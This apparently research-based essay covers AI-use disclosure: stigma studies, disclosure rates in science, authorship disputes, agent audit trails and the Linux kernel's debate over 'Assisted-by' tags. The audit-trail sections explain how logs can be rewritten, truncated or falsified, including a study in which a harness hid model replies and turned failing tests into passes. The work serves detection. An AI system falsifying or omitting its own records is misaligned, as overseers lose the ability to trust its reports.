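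A detailed statement may do less harm than a vague one. *How to Disclose?* (2026) reports a crowdfunding experiment in which backers judged projects more favourably when creators were explicit about how they had used AI. Explicit statements reduced the suspicion that creators were misleading people about AI, but backers were still far less willing to fund projects that relied heavily on it. Schilke and Reimann compared disclosure with no disclosure, whereas this experiment compared two ways of disclosing, so the findings do not contradict each other.

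An employee who declares AI use could lose colleagues' practical support as well as their esteem. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* reports that people were less inclined to help colleagues who worked with AI, because they saw those colleagues as dependent on it.

### Would universal disclosure remove the stigma?

Requiring everyone to declare their AI use might get more people to disclose it, but declarations could still single them out. In a team where a fifth of the staff use AI, the rule would identify that fifth. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. However, their participants judged isolated cases and did not work in an office where they saw declarations every day.

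The spread of AI use among the people who read the declarations looks more important. Using Acar and colleagues' results, the average penalty should be roughly:

(share of adopters × −0.02) + (share of non-adopters × −0.46)

Butler and colleagues report an adoption rate of 41% in that company. At that rate, the formula gives an average of −0.28, close to the measured −0.31. At Microsoft's rate of 97.8%, the formula gives −0.03, and they found no detectable penalty there.

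The calculation assumes that new adopters come to think like the earlier ones. Early adopters may have liked AI from the start, while people pressured into using it could remain suspicious of colleagues who use it. Reimann told Ober that trust also fell among people who knew AI well and used it often. In their article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann leave open whether the penalty will fade as AI spreads.

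Employees may also have several audiences with different attitudes to AI. Some respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would tell colleagues about their AI use but not clients. One lecturer faced the opposite pressure and would not share a failed AI experiment with colleagues who were enthusiastic about the technology. Another respondent was not ashamed of the work but still felt a need to be careful about disclosing AI's part in it. A company where everyone uses AI could therefore get frank internal declarations while staff still remove them from reports to customers.

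An employer can make it less risky for staff to declare AI use by limiting who sees the declaration. If it wants declarations mainly to trace faults, it can keep them in a restricted record that managers who decide on pay and promotion cannot see. However, a reviewer who does not know an agent wrote the code may not look for the mistakes that agents tend to make.

### Declared and actual use in research

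Anyone can analyse the text of published research papers to estimate AI use and compare the estimate with what the papers declare. He and Bu examined 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI writing assistance in the methods or acknowledgements, about 0.1%. The rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025. For that quarter, they estimated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

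The journals' rules did not seem to affect how much authors used AI. About 70% of the 5,114 journals in the study had AI policies, nearly all of which required disclosure, and AI use grew at a similar rate in journals with and without them. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, roughly the share one would expect if the policies had no effect. Some journals may have introduced their rules too recently for any effect to show.

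The gap between using AI and disclosing it is wider in astronomy. In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) counted words that language models favour, such as "delve" and "pivotal", in 207,111 papers. They used papers from before 2020 to estimate how often people write these words unaided, and 392 papers that disclosed AI use to estimate how often the words appear in assisted writing. They concluded that 54% of papers from 2025 showed signs of language-model use, but only 0.81% disclosed it.

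The 54% estimate relies on an assumption about how common these words would be today if nobody used AI, which cannot be observed. Other reasonable assumptions raise the estimate to about 80%, and none of the variations that Saad and Ting tried brought it below 36%. Even at 36%, there would be about 44 papers with a trace of AI use for every paper that declared it. This gap does not show how many authors broke disclosure rules, because some publishers do not require authors to report using AI for grammar, clarity or language editing. Almost all the authors who disclosed AI use had used it for these purposes.

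Asking each author directly seems to help. JAMA Network and BMJ, two groups of medical journals, ask about AI use when authors submit a manuscript. In a research letter to *JAMA*, Perlis and colleagues found that 3.3% of more than 105,000 submissions to JAMA Network journals disclosed AI use. Schroter and colleagues, in another letter, reported 5.7% of more than 25,000 submissions to BMJ journals. Both rates are far higher than the 0.1% that He and Bu found, although the fields and dates differ. They are probably still well below actual use.

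Computer scientists disclose AI use much more often, but not always the uses their readers most want to know about. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosure statements in 40% of papers accepted at the EMNLP 2025 conference and 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026. The 109 researchers they surveyed thought disclosure was most necessary when AI generated synthetic data, developed theories or proposed hypotheses, and when there was little human involvement. They thought it much less necessary for editing for readability. Yet papers most often disclosed using AI to polish text and edit code.

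Respondents also expected authors to accept responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but authors did not do so in 98% of the actual statements at EMNLP and 77% at ICLR. Readers of those statements could learn that a chatbot had improved the English but not who had checked the statistics.

The share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and about 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research (Abrishami, 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use, up from 4%*). De Bie read all 152 new papers in two branches of mathematics from one week in September. Of these, 34.9% reported using AI for the mathematics itself, 5.3% reported other uses, 3.9% declared no AI use, and 55.9% had no statement. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to *Quanta Magazine*.

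More AI use and more openness about it may both have contributed to this rise, and the counts cannot separate the two. De Bie also wrote to every paper's authors and received 33 replies, in which several authors promised to add a statement. A polite question from a colleague evidently persuaded some people who had not disclosed anything unprompted. Springer has told the editors of a journal where De Bie is on the board that it will require AI statements for new submissions by the end of 2026.

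### Credit, authorship and responsibility

A declaration can describe a model's contribution without making the model an author. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) explains that most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. Bovens's definition of accountability excludes AI tools for a similar reason.

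AI companies and researchers have tested the rule. *What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, describes a February 2026 paper in which four physicists listed OpenAI's Kevin Weil as a co-author "on behalf of" the company's model ChatGPT 5.2. A later OpenAI paper on a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős listed only "OpenAI" as its author. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck argued that the whole company had achieved the result and that naming the people who prompted the model and checked the proof would single out those at the end of the process. Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author, according to *Quanta Magazine*'s *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026).

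The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, asks researchers to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for anything AI-generated that they publish under their names. It also reserves authorship for humans. Some mathematicians declined to sign because they think a system that produces a valid proof may deserve authorship. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* defends this restriction as a political choice rather than a consequence of the concept of an author.

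Both sides have a point, because authorship combines credit for the ideas with responsibility for the result. Readers lose information about where a proof came from if the byline leaves out the model's part, and they need someone to ask if they find an error. "OpenAI" is at least an organisation that can answer and suffer consequences, but the name doesn't identify the person who checked the argument. "Claude" alone identifies neither a person nor an organisation.

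Contribution statements can record both what a model did and who checked it. Many journals already publish them, often using a standard list of fourteen roles that includes software, formal analysis and validation. A paper could credit a model with part of the formal analysis and name the person who validated it. Company reports could use the same format. The person investigating the grading script would then know whom to interview, however the dispute over bylines is settled.

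### Why sincere declarations can be wrong

People who declare their AI use honestly may still misjudge what the model did, because it is hard to remember after a long conversation which ideas came from whom. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a tool for reconstructing who contributed what from the conversation log.

CoTrace treats a goal as a desired outcome together with a set of requirements. A requirement is the smallest condition that someone could check separately, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" in a travel plan. A language model divides the log into individual actions and labels each one according to whether it shapes the goal, executes it or does something else. It then records who created, revised or deleted each requirement, and judges whether earlier actions influenced it directly, implicitly or not at all. The tool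 turns these judgements into scores and adds them up:

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

Here M is the contribution of participant p, acting in role ρ, to requirement r. The sum covers all of that participant's actions a in that role, and I is the influence of each action on the requirement.

Suppose the employee who requested the grading script asked only for "something that marks the answers". The agent's draft skipped blank answers, and the employee wrote, "Count those as passes for now." The employee created that requirement and would probably remember doing so. CoTrace would also give the agent some credit for shaping it, because its draft raised the question of blanks. With invented scores of 1 for the direct action and 0.5 for the indirect one, a third of the contribution would belong to the agent.

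Kim and colleagues applied the tool to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Models accounted for only 11–26% of the goal-shaping, but their share was higher for detailed requirements. Users generally decided what they wanted, and models filled in many of the details. In simulations where models played both user and assistant, vaguer instructions raised the assistant's share of the requirements from 31% to 70%. People who say they told the AI what to do can therefore be describing very different collaborations.

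Ten people who used AI at least weekly took part in the user study. Each did one travel-planning session with a language model and one with a human partner. They rated their own and the model's contributions to the AI session on a five-point scale, looked at CoTrace's analysis of the conversation and then rated them again. On average, they lowered their rating of their own part in carrying out the work by 1.8 points and raised their rating of the model's part by 0.5. Nine of the ten said they had noticed something about the collaboration that they had missed before. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

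Participants' views of who had shaped the goals changed less predictably. Their ratings of the model's contribution moved by 1.6 points on average, but some rose and others fell, so the average rating fell by only 0.4. Some participants had apparently given the model too little credit and others too much. An employer therefore could not correct staff declarations by assuming that everyone understates AI's part by the same amount.

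The way models influence people helps explain these mistakes. In a small sample of requirements that users had introduced under the model's influence, 60% were reactions to something the model had produced, such as a draft. People can easily remember typing a requirement and forget what prompted it. They may also fail to declare a choice that the model made without their input, because they never noticed it.

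The study is small, and the planning task was familiar to the participants. They may also have moved their ratings towards the numbers on the screen. Manual checks found CoTrace's labels more than 90% accurate, but its contribution scores are estimates, so a revised rating is not necessarily correct. The results are still good evidence that people's first accounts were unstable, since looking at their own conversation was enough to change them.

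Reviewers who knew more about how students had used AI still disagreed about what should follow. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, to review two students' conversations with a chatbot about an assignment. After using CoTrace, the assistants revised their estimates of how much the students had relied on AI in three of the four cases. One assistant then gave a student a score of 0, while the other left the same student's score at 100. An employer would face the same disagreement unless it had decided beforehand how much AI help to allow. To use CoTrace, it would also need to have kept the conversations, because the tool cannot reconstruct them from the finished work or from a declaration.

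## Audit trails of what people and agents did

Software writes most entries in an audit trail as events happen, so the trail relies less on people's memory than a declaration does. Its value as evidence depends on what each entry contains and whether anyone could have changed or omitted entries.

### One task from request to merge

A full trail of the work on the grading script would contain at least these entries:

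| Step | What the entry contains | What the investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The employee's identity | Who asked for the script |
| Start of the session | The agent's own identifier and version, and the person it acts for | Whether the agent or the employee took each later step |
| Call to the model | The model requested, the model that replied, and settings such as the random seed | Which model to search for in other projects |
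| Instructions | The employee's prompt and any standing instructions | Whether someone asked for blank answers to pass |
| Data read | Each file the agent opened, with its digital fingerprint | Whether the agent copied the bug from an older script |
| Tool calls | Each command, its details and its result | Whether the agent tried the script on hand-graded answers |
| Output | The code the agent produced, with its fingerprint | Whether someone edited the code before the merge |
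| Approval | The reviewer's identity and the exact version approved | Who accepted the script, and whether it changed afterwards |

Each entry also needs a timestamp and a shared task identifier, so that the investigator can order the events and separate this task from others running that afternoon.

Many AI applications already record some of this for engineers who monitor speed, cost and errors. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for such data so that different monitoring tools can read it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the data source and the random seed. Prompts and standing instructions are recorded only if developers switch them on. A company that kept the default settings would therefore have no record of the sentence about blank answers.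 For document searches, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* similarly include the collection searched in the standard record, but leave out the query and the documents returned.

These conventions may still change. Wang (2026), writing for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by 21 August. A company that adopts them now should record which version each log follows, or later searches may miss entries that use an older field name.

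The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on minimum requirements for audit records. Under the July 2026 draft (IETF, 2026), records must include the agent's authenticated identity, the person or system it acts for, the tool it used, the action it requested, whether that action was allowed or refused, and a time and task identifier. They must also include any risk assessment that influenced the decision and any later withdrawal of access. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), but it remains a work in progress.

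Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the minimum for a log covers the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. Investigators often need those details. For example, a log could meet the minimum by recording that the agent ran the grading script, without recording which answers the agent ran it on.

### Joining technical events to decisions

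Ojewale and colleagues propose a framework that puts technical events and human decisions in one trail. Small pieces of software called emitters add an entry when, for example, a training run starts, an evaluation finishes or a new version goes live. People add their decisions as entries of three types. An *Approval* authorises a step such as a deployment. A *RiskWaiver* allows an exception to a normal control, for a limited time or purpose. An *Attestation* is a statement that something is true, for instance that an evaluation is complete. Each decision entry records the decision's owner, the reasons for it, the models or datasets it covers and references to supporting documents.

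In the grading case, suppose the company normally checks its grading scripts against human graders, but a manager let the team skip this for one release. If the trail contained only technical events, the missing check would look like an oversight by the employee. A recorded waiver would show who accepted the risk and whether the exception had expired by the time the company used the script for the next release.

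Technical and decision entries share a short list of fields, including the time, the actor, the type of event and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An investigator can filter the trail for one model and read the technical changes and the approvals in order. An organisation can also add its own rules, such as requiring an *Approval* before every *DeploymentCompleted* entry. Software could then find each deployment that lacked one.

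The framework also allows for work that crosses company boundaries. A supplier that will not share its logs can give customers a signed reference to a log entry and a fingerprint of the model or document involved. An auditor who later obtains the original can confirm that it matches the fingerprint.

Ojewale and colleagues built an open-source Python library to show that the idea is practical. A few lines of code connect it to a training script, and managers use a command-line tool to record the reason for each decision and its scope. The library covers only part of the framework. The researchers leave to future work how auditors would use such trails and whether having one changes anyone's behaviour. Decisions also appear in the trail only if someone enters them, so a waiver that a manager grants in a chat message will be missing unless someone copies it across.

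### Detecting changes to a log

An employee who approved a faulty script might want to alter the approval record. A hash chain makes most such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The same input always produces the same fingerprint, and for a function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

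Let eᵢ be the i-th entry in the log and hᵢ the fingerprint stored with it. The chain follows the rule

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

where H is the hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so Ojewale and colleagues' library uses the fixed word "GENESIS" as h₀. Writing out the first three steps gives

h₃ = H(H(H(h₀ || e₁) || e₂) || e₃)

so each fingerprint depends on every entry up to that point.

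Suppose e₁ is the request for the grading script, e₂ is the approval at 14:02 and e₃ is the test result at 14:10. The reviewer changes the time in e₂ to 14:12, so that the approval seems to follow the test. If the reviewer leaves h₂ alone, anyone who recomputes H(h₁ || e₂) will get a value different from h₂. If the reviewer also replaces h₂, the stored h₃ will no longer match. To hide the edit, the reviewer has to recompute every fingerprint from the altered entry to the end of the log.

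Someone with full control of the log can rewrite the chain so that it passes every internal check, because the formula contains no secret. Detecting the change requires an anchor, a copy of a recent fingerprint held where the log's owner cannot alter it. An auditor recomputes the chain up to the anchored entry and compares the result with the anchor. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, suggests keeping anchors in write-once storage or a public append-only log. Digital signatures do not remove the need for an anchor if the owner also holds the signing key. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that people who rely on a log that the operator runs alone still have to trust the operator.

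Deleting the newest entries is even easier. If someone removes the last five entries from a log of 100, the first 95 still satisfy the formula, since no entry refers to a later one. The loss can be detected only with an anchor, which is a copy of h₁₀₀ or of the number of entries, kept outside the log. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated it, but they treat the anchor as optional, and without one, replaying can't detect missing entries at the end. An anchor protects only the entries that existed when it was made. If a company anchors its log at midnight, someone could delete an afternoon's approvals at six that evening without leaving any sign.

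The technique long predates AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), another logging system, traces it to work on timestamps by Haber and Stornetta. Later designs arrange the fingerprints in a tree, so an auditor can confirm that an entry belongs to a million-entry log by checking about 20 fingerprints.

Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, measured how much time a hash chain adds, using an open-source library. Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, compared with 0.24 for adding it to an ordinary list. That is 93 times as long, but about 0.02% of a model call that lasts a tenth of a second. The time per event rose from about 27 microseconds in a log of 100 entries to 39 in a log of 100,000. Checking all 100,000 entries took 1.21 seconds.

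Nakrani also edited, reordered, deleted and inserted entries at random, 500 times each, and the library detected all 2,000 changes. The formula predicts this, so the test mainly confirms that the software follows it. Nakrani assumes that the software recorded events accurately in the first place. The paper leaves anchoring to future work, so the results don't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole chain.

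### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain cannot show that a log is complete. If an agent makes tool calls a, b and c but its software records only a and b, the entries and fingerprints will be identical to those from a session without c, so no calculation on the log can reveal the omission. Zhao proves this more generally, including for signed and anchored logs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system with outside anchors, states that completeness is not one of its goals.

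Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Hearsay* that an agent's log can be false even when its hash chain verifies. They added a hash chain to a harness, the software that runs an agent, passes its commands to tools and usually writes its log. They then made the harness falsify its own record as it ran. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

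Some logs have gaps even though no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, this fault and a similar one left 19 records missing tool calls that the model had made. Dai and colleagues checked 365 unaltered records and found that 33 were misleading, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. A reader could not have identified these from the records alone.

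Dai and colleagues propose keeping a second record, written by software outside the harness's control. It captures the traffic between harness and model, the processes the agent starts and the files it changes. A program then compares the two records. Entries missing from the harness's log are omissions, and entries found only in that log are likely inventions. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

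Recording both the traffic and the processes proved important in a case close to the grading script. The researchers changed the output of failing tests to a pass before it reached the model or the log, so the traffic record contained the same false result as the log. The operating system's record of how each test process ended revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

Few organisations can get this protection by installing a standard product. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. However, a company may already have some independent records. The server that hosts its code can record the merge, and the model's supplier may keep a copy of each call. Dai and colleagues retrieved the supplier's copies of 708 calls, and all of them exactly matched the researchers' own second record.

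Approvals need an independent record too. Zhao describes a fictional firm whose policy requires a person to use a separate server to authorise each external email that has an attachment. For one email, the agent's log shows that someone clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the server's complete log has no authorisation for it. That one email disproves the firm's claim that it followed the policy. To prove the claim, the firm would have to match every such email to an authorisation and show that no email could have bypassed the records.

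### Failures of identity, version and retention

Agents often work under an employee's account, so the log attributes their actions to that employee, who may not have known about them. The IETF draft avoids this by requiring separate fields for the agent and the person it acts for. Some platforms run many agents for each customer. For these platforms, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, proposes giving every agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns. If a platform reused identifiers, an old log entry could point to an agent that did not exist when the entry was made.

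Shared credentials cause a similar problem. In another part of Zhao's example, the agent's signed log lists three emails, but the mail server recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. Until another record identifies the sender, nobody can tell whether the agent broke the policy.

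When an agent starts a sub-agent for part of a task, a log can also lose the link between the sub-agent and the employee's original request. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a separate record each time an agent hands over work. The sub-agent would get narrower permissions than its parent and attach the chain of delegation to every request it sends. The services that receive those requests would keep their own records, so the history would not depend on the agents alone.

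Suppliers can change the model behind a product name without the customer changing anything. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the requested and responding models, which helps because a request for "gpt-4" might get a reply from a specific version such as "gpt-4-0613". But its conventions only recommend recording the responding model, while they require the requested model whenever it is available. Zhao recommends also recording the versions of the approval system and the tool descriptions.

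Evidence can be lost when logs are kept too briefly. The company relied on the grading script for three months before anyone noticed the bug, so deleting prompts after 30 days would have destroyed the most useful evidence. Logs can also be lost by accident. Zhao's firm loses an hour of authorisation records when it moves its data to new storage, and a later auditor cannot determine whether anyone approved an email sent in that hour. Zhao argues that the auditor should report the loss as a failure of record-keeping, not as proof of a violation, because the approval may have existed.

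Logs can also be too long for anyone to read. Ojewale and colleagues expect a busy system to produce millions of entries and call for tools that summarise them and flag unusual events. AuditWeave links each entry to the ones it depends on, so a reviewer can start from a conclusion and work backwards. Tracing back through a chain of 100,000 linked events, the worst case Nakrani tested, took about a tenth of a second. For the grading script, the investigator could start from the commit and see only the entries it depends on.

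AI models can help people read these records, within limits. Dai and colleagues gave three models the records of coding sessions, and the models correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 91%, 74% and 81% of cases. Given only the final code, they named it in 17% of cases at most. They were much worse at noticing that someone had altered a record. One model flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones. Another flagged 85% of altered records, but also 42% of unaltered ones. Human readers, deciding by majority vote among three, flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of unaltered ones. A company can reasonably use a model to look for a bug's cause, but it should use a program that compares independent records to find missing or invented entries.

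### How much of each prompt to keep

The strongest argument for storing prompts in full is that no other field shows what someone asked for. *KYA* (2026), a system for supervising agents, keeps full prompts, along with responses, messages between agents, human approvals and the exact text of each tool call, including database queries.

Such a log poses the same privacy risks as any other system that captures every prompt. OpenTelemetry warns that message fields are likely to contain sensitive and personal information, and lets developers filter or shorten those fields. A central archive of complete prompts would also attract attackers.

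One alternative is to store a fingerprint in place of the text. AuditWeave can do this for source documents, which lets a company prove which exact file informed a decision without copying the file into the log. This works well when the original is kept elsewhere, but prompts often aren't, and a fingerprint cannot recover them. If the employee had deleted the conversation, the fingerprint would show only that a prompt had existed. Fingerprints also protect short, predictable text less well than they seem to, because someone can compute the fingerprints of likely prompts and look for a match.

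Encryption offers a better compromise for important work. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of entries by default and lets the operator reveal them one event at a time. An investigator could then read the prompts for the grading script without seeing what else the employee did that day. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries after a set period but keeps the entries. Its hash chain covers a fingerprint of the contents, not the encrypted text, so the company can still verify the chain after the deletion. It can prove that an event took place and what the system decided, though it can no longer read the prompt.

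How long to keep records depends on how long a mistake could go unnoticed and how much harm it could do. For code that grades a model before release, the company has good reason to keep encrypted prompts for as long as it relies on the scores. For routine emails, it may be enough to keep the prompts for a few weeks or not at all, and to keep the basic fields for longer. Ojewale and colleagues also suggest logging each export of the trail, which would give employees some evidence of who had looked at their prompts.

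## Labels that mark AI-written code

An audit trail usually sits in a separate system, which may have deleted its entries by the time anyone needs them. A label in the code base stays with the code, so anyone with a copy can read it years later. But labels are short, people can leave them off, and later edits can separate them from the lines they describe.

### What a commit records

Most software teams keep their code in Git, a program that stores every version of a project. Each saved version, called a commit, includes a message and the names of an author and a committer. The author wrote the change and the committer added it to the code base. These can be different people, as when a maintainer applies a change that someone sent by email. Git takes both names from the computer's settings without checking them, so an AI agent on an employee's laptop will commit under the employee's name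 unless someone has configured it otherwise.

Git has no field for the tools that helped to write a change. Teams add this information in commit trailers. The commit for the grading script might look like this:

```
Add script that grades model answers

Compare each answer with the reference answer and mark it as a
pass or a failure. An agent wrote the comparison and its tests.
I checked 50 verdicts against hand-graded answers.

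Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:model-4.1
Co-authored-by: Ben Okafor <ben@example.com>
Signed-off-by: Ana Silva <ana@example.com>
```

In the Linux kernel and many other open-source projects, a person who adds a "Signed-off-by" line to a change certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they wrote the change or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence. Maintainers who pass the change along add their own lines, so the lines also show the route it took. Signing off does not certify that the code works or that the signer has checked it.

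The "Co-authored-by" label credits a second author, and code-hosting sites such as GitHub display both names. Some coding agents add themselves to commits this way. The label carries no legal promise and doesn't show how the two divided the work. "Assisted-by" discloses that a tool helped but keeps the person as the author.

From this message, an investigator would know to question Ana Silva and to search other projects for the same model version. They would also see that the agent wrote both the comparison and its tests. This is a reason for suspicion, because an agent that misunderstood blank answers could make the same mistake in a test. The message does not include the prompt or show which lines the agent wrote.

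### How the Linux kernel got its rule

Developers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, work for many different companies. They send their changes, called patches, to public mailing lists, where they also argue about the rules. The archives of these lists contain an unusually full account of a large project deciding what purpose a label for AI-written code should serve.

*On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) traces the debate to a June 2025 talk by Sasha Levin, a kernel maintainer who had used a language model to generate a patch. Steven Rostedt, who had accepted a patch written entirely by AI, learned of its origin only from a news article. Rostedt told the mailing list that if he had known, he would have read the patch more closely and found a very minor mistake.

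Two proposals followed in July. *Tool disclosure tag* (Gilbert, 2025) suggested a "Generated-by" line for any tool that had produced a substantial part of a patch, including older programs that rewrite code by fixed rules. Contributors would include the prompt where possible. *Add AI coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel* (Levin, 2025) proposed "Co-developed-by", the kernel's existing line for a second author, followed by the exact model. Levin's patches also put instructions in the files that coding agents read when they start work, so that agents would add the line themselves. In Levin's example, an agent corrected a missing apostrophe in a document and labelled the commit with its own full version number.

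"Co-developed-by" posed a legal problem because kernel rules normally require a co-developer to sign off too. Kees Cook, who works on kernel security, pointed out that a sign-off from a model would imply that it had agreed to a certificate, which it cannot do. Levin's rules already barred agents from signing off. David Hildenbrand and Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested "Assisted-by", a new label with no existing sign-off requirement.

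Developers also disagreed about how much help from a tool should require disclosure. Levin asked whether a contributor must credit a checking program that proposes a one-line correction, and whether the answer changes if the program applies the correction itself. Rostedt proposed that "if AI creates any algorithm for you then it must be disclosed". The boundary was still unclear in March 2026, when Levin (2026) discussed a patch by Theodore Ts'o that contained no AI-written code but quoted concerns from an AI review in its commit description.

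The deeper disagreement was about who would use the label, and when. Jakub Kicinski thought it mattered only while someone was reviewing the patch, and that in the permanent history it would be free advertising for AI companies. Anyone who needed the information later could follow the link in a commit to the original email. Cook at first saw no use for a standard label either, but changed position a day later. Cook had once had to find every commit by a particular set of authors for a security audit, and did not want to search old emails to do the same for an AI agent. Rostedt added that if several developers' code had the same kind of bug, a label could show that they had all used the same tool. Dan Williams doubted that it would be so clear, because prompts and extra training can make the same model behave differently.

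At their annual summit in Tokyo in December 2025, Linux kernel maintainers discussed whether to label AI-written code. According to LWN's *Leading items* (2025), Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over what enters it, saw no need for a special tag and wanted to encourage disclosure without hard rules. Ts'o warned that some people would lie. Levin agreed to document an "Assisted-by" tag but not to enforce it, and observed that models at least follow the documentation they read.

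Torvalds merged the resulting document in February 2026, and it shipped with Linux 7.0. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* barred AI agents from adding "Signed-off-by" and made the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code, checking its licence and taking full responsibility for the contribution. It asked for a tag in this form, where the last two items are optional analysis programs:

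```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

### The dispute of July 2026

Five months later, Christian Brauner, who maintains part of the kernel's file-system code, asked why the project wanted so much detail. In *Simplify attribution*, Brauner (2026) proposed cutting the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), but admitted to preferring no disclosure rule at all. Brauner complained that the history had become an advertising platform for proprietary products. Apart from the core contributors, most people did not disclose their AI use anyway.

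Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. The project could find the commits that might be affected if a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, or if a model turned out to favour a certain type of security flaw. In his reply (2026), Corbet did not predict whether either reason would prove useful. He reported that 706 commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2 had the tag, about 5% of the total. He asked what people thought the true share was, and argued that the project should either enforce the rule seriously or drop it.

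The next day Jeff Layton, another file-system developer, proposed removing the requirement. In a November 2025 exchange that appears in Corbet's *LLM disclosure* (2025), he had himself been unsure whether or how to credit Claude Code, which he had used for the first version of a patch. Layton gave three reasons in the removal patch, which *Remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (Pinchart, 2026) quotes in full: people followed the rule unevenly, the tags advertised AI companies, and nobody had explained what the information was for.

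Lorenzo Stoakes, who works on memory management, answered each point. He argued that uneven compliance did not make the rule worthless, because every kernel rule is broken sometimes. He agreed about the advertising and was happy to drop the model's name. He said the tag was useful because it helped reviewers raise the subject of AI with contributors, who might otherwise take offence, and because it provided some data, though incomplete, for tracing bad patches and comparing bug rates. When Chuck Lever objected that self-reported tags were almost useless for analysis, Stoakes (2026) conceded that they had "highly dubious value as _data_" but said he had found them useful in practice.

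The objection about data is a strong one, as a simple example shows. Suppose AI helped with 20 of every 100 commits but only 5 have the tag. A search for affected commits would then find a quarter of them. Suppose also that 6% of AI-assisted commits contain a bug, compared with 3% of the others. The 95 untagged commits include 15 where AI helped, so their bug rate is

(15 × 6% + 80 × 3%) / 95 ≈ 3.5%

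and AI-assisted code would appear to have 1.7 times as many bugs when the true figure is twice as many. Even that assumes that contributors who add the tag are as careful as those who leave it off, which seems unlikely.

In an exchange with Stoakes (2026), Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, wanted only a signal that someone had used a model, in order to review the patch accordingly. Kroah-Hartman already found the tags useful and had no interest in statistics. A contributor could make up the model's name. Layton (2026) replied by asking whether reviewers meant to give these patches extra attention, ignore them or count them, because the answer should determine the format. Layton had no strong preference about whether to keep the tag.

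Ts'o saw a practical difficulty with model names because some developers use unreleased products whose names are not public. Ts'o also thought that the tool around the model, such as Codex or Claude Code, was starting to matter too. Mauro Carvalho Chehab, replying to Ts'o, saw no more reason to credit a language model than a compiler or a search engine. Carvalho Chehab (2026) suggested teaching Sashiko, an AI reviewer that kernel developers already use, to flag AI-written patches, which would mean guessing at authorship.

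Vlastimil Babka argued against the rule that best fits the research on disclosure. He said that nobody can prove a contributor used AI, so the rule penalises honest people and they will stop disclosing. Laurent Pinchart replied that contributors caught lying are penalised too, because maintainers will be slower to accept their patches. Stoakes (2026) had told one such contributor to rebuild trust, but other developers objected and the discussion became long and draining. The penalty for lying therefore depended on maintainers being willing to have that argument.

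Corbet found that many contributors left out the tag because they did not know the rule. When asked about the source of their work, they tended to admit to using AI, apologise and add the tag from then on. Stoakes (2026) argued that a written rule made such conversations possible. De Bie had a similar experience with mathematicians.

Many in the discussion cared more about what the model had done than about which model it was. One developer suggested a short comment after the tag, from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner (2026) replied that each part of the kernel could set such rules for itself, since nobody would enforce them everywhere. Hildenbrand drafted a version that required the tag and a brief account of how AI was used, but only when AI had generated significant portions of the code, comments or description. Stoakes (2026)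 supported the draft.

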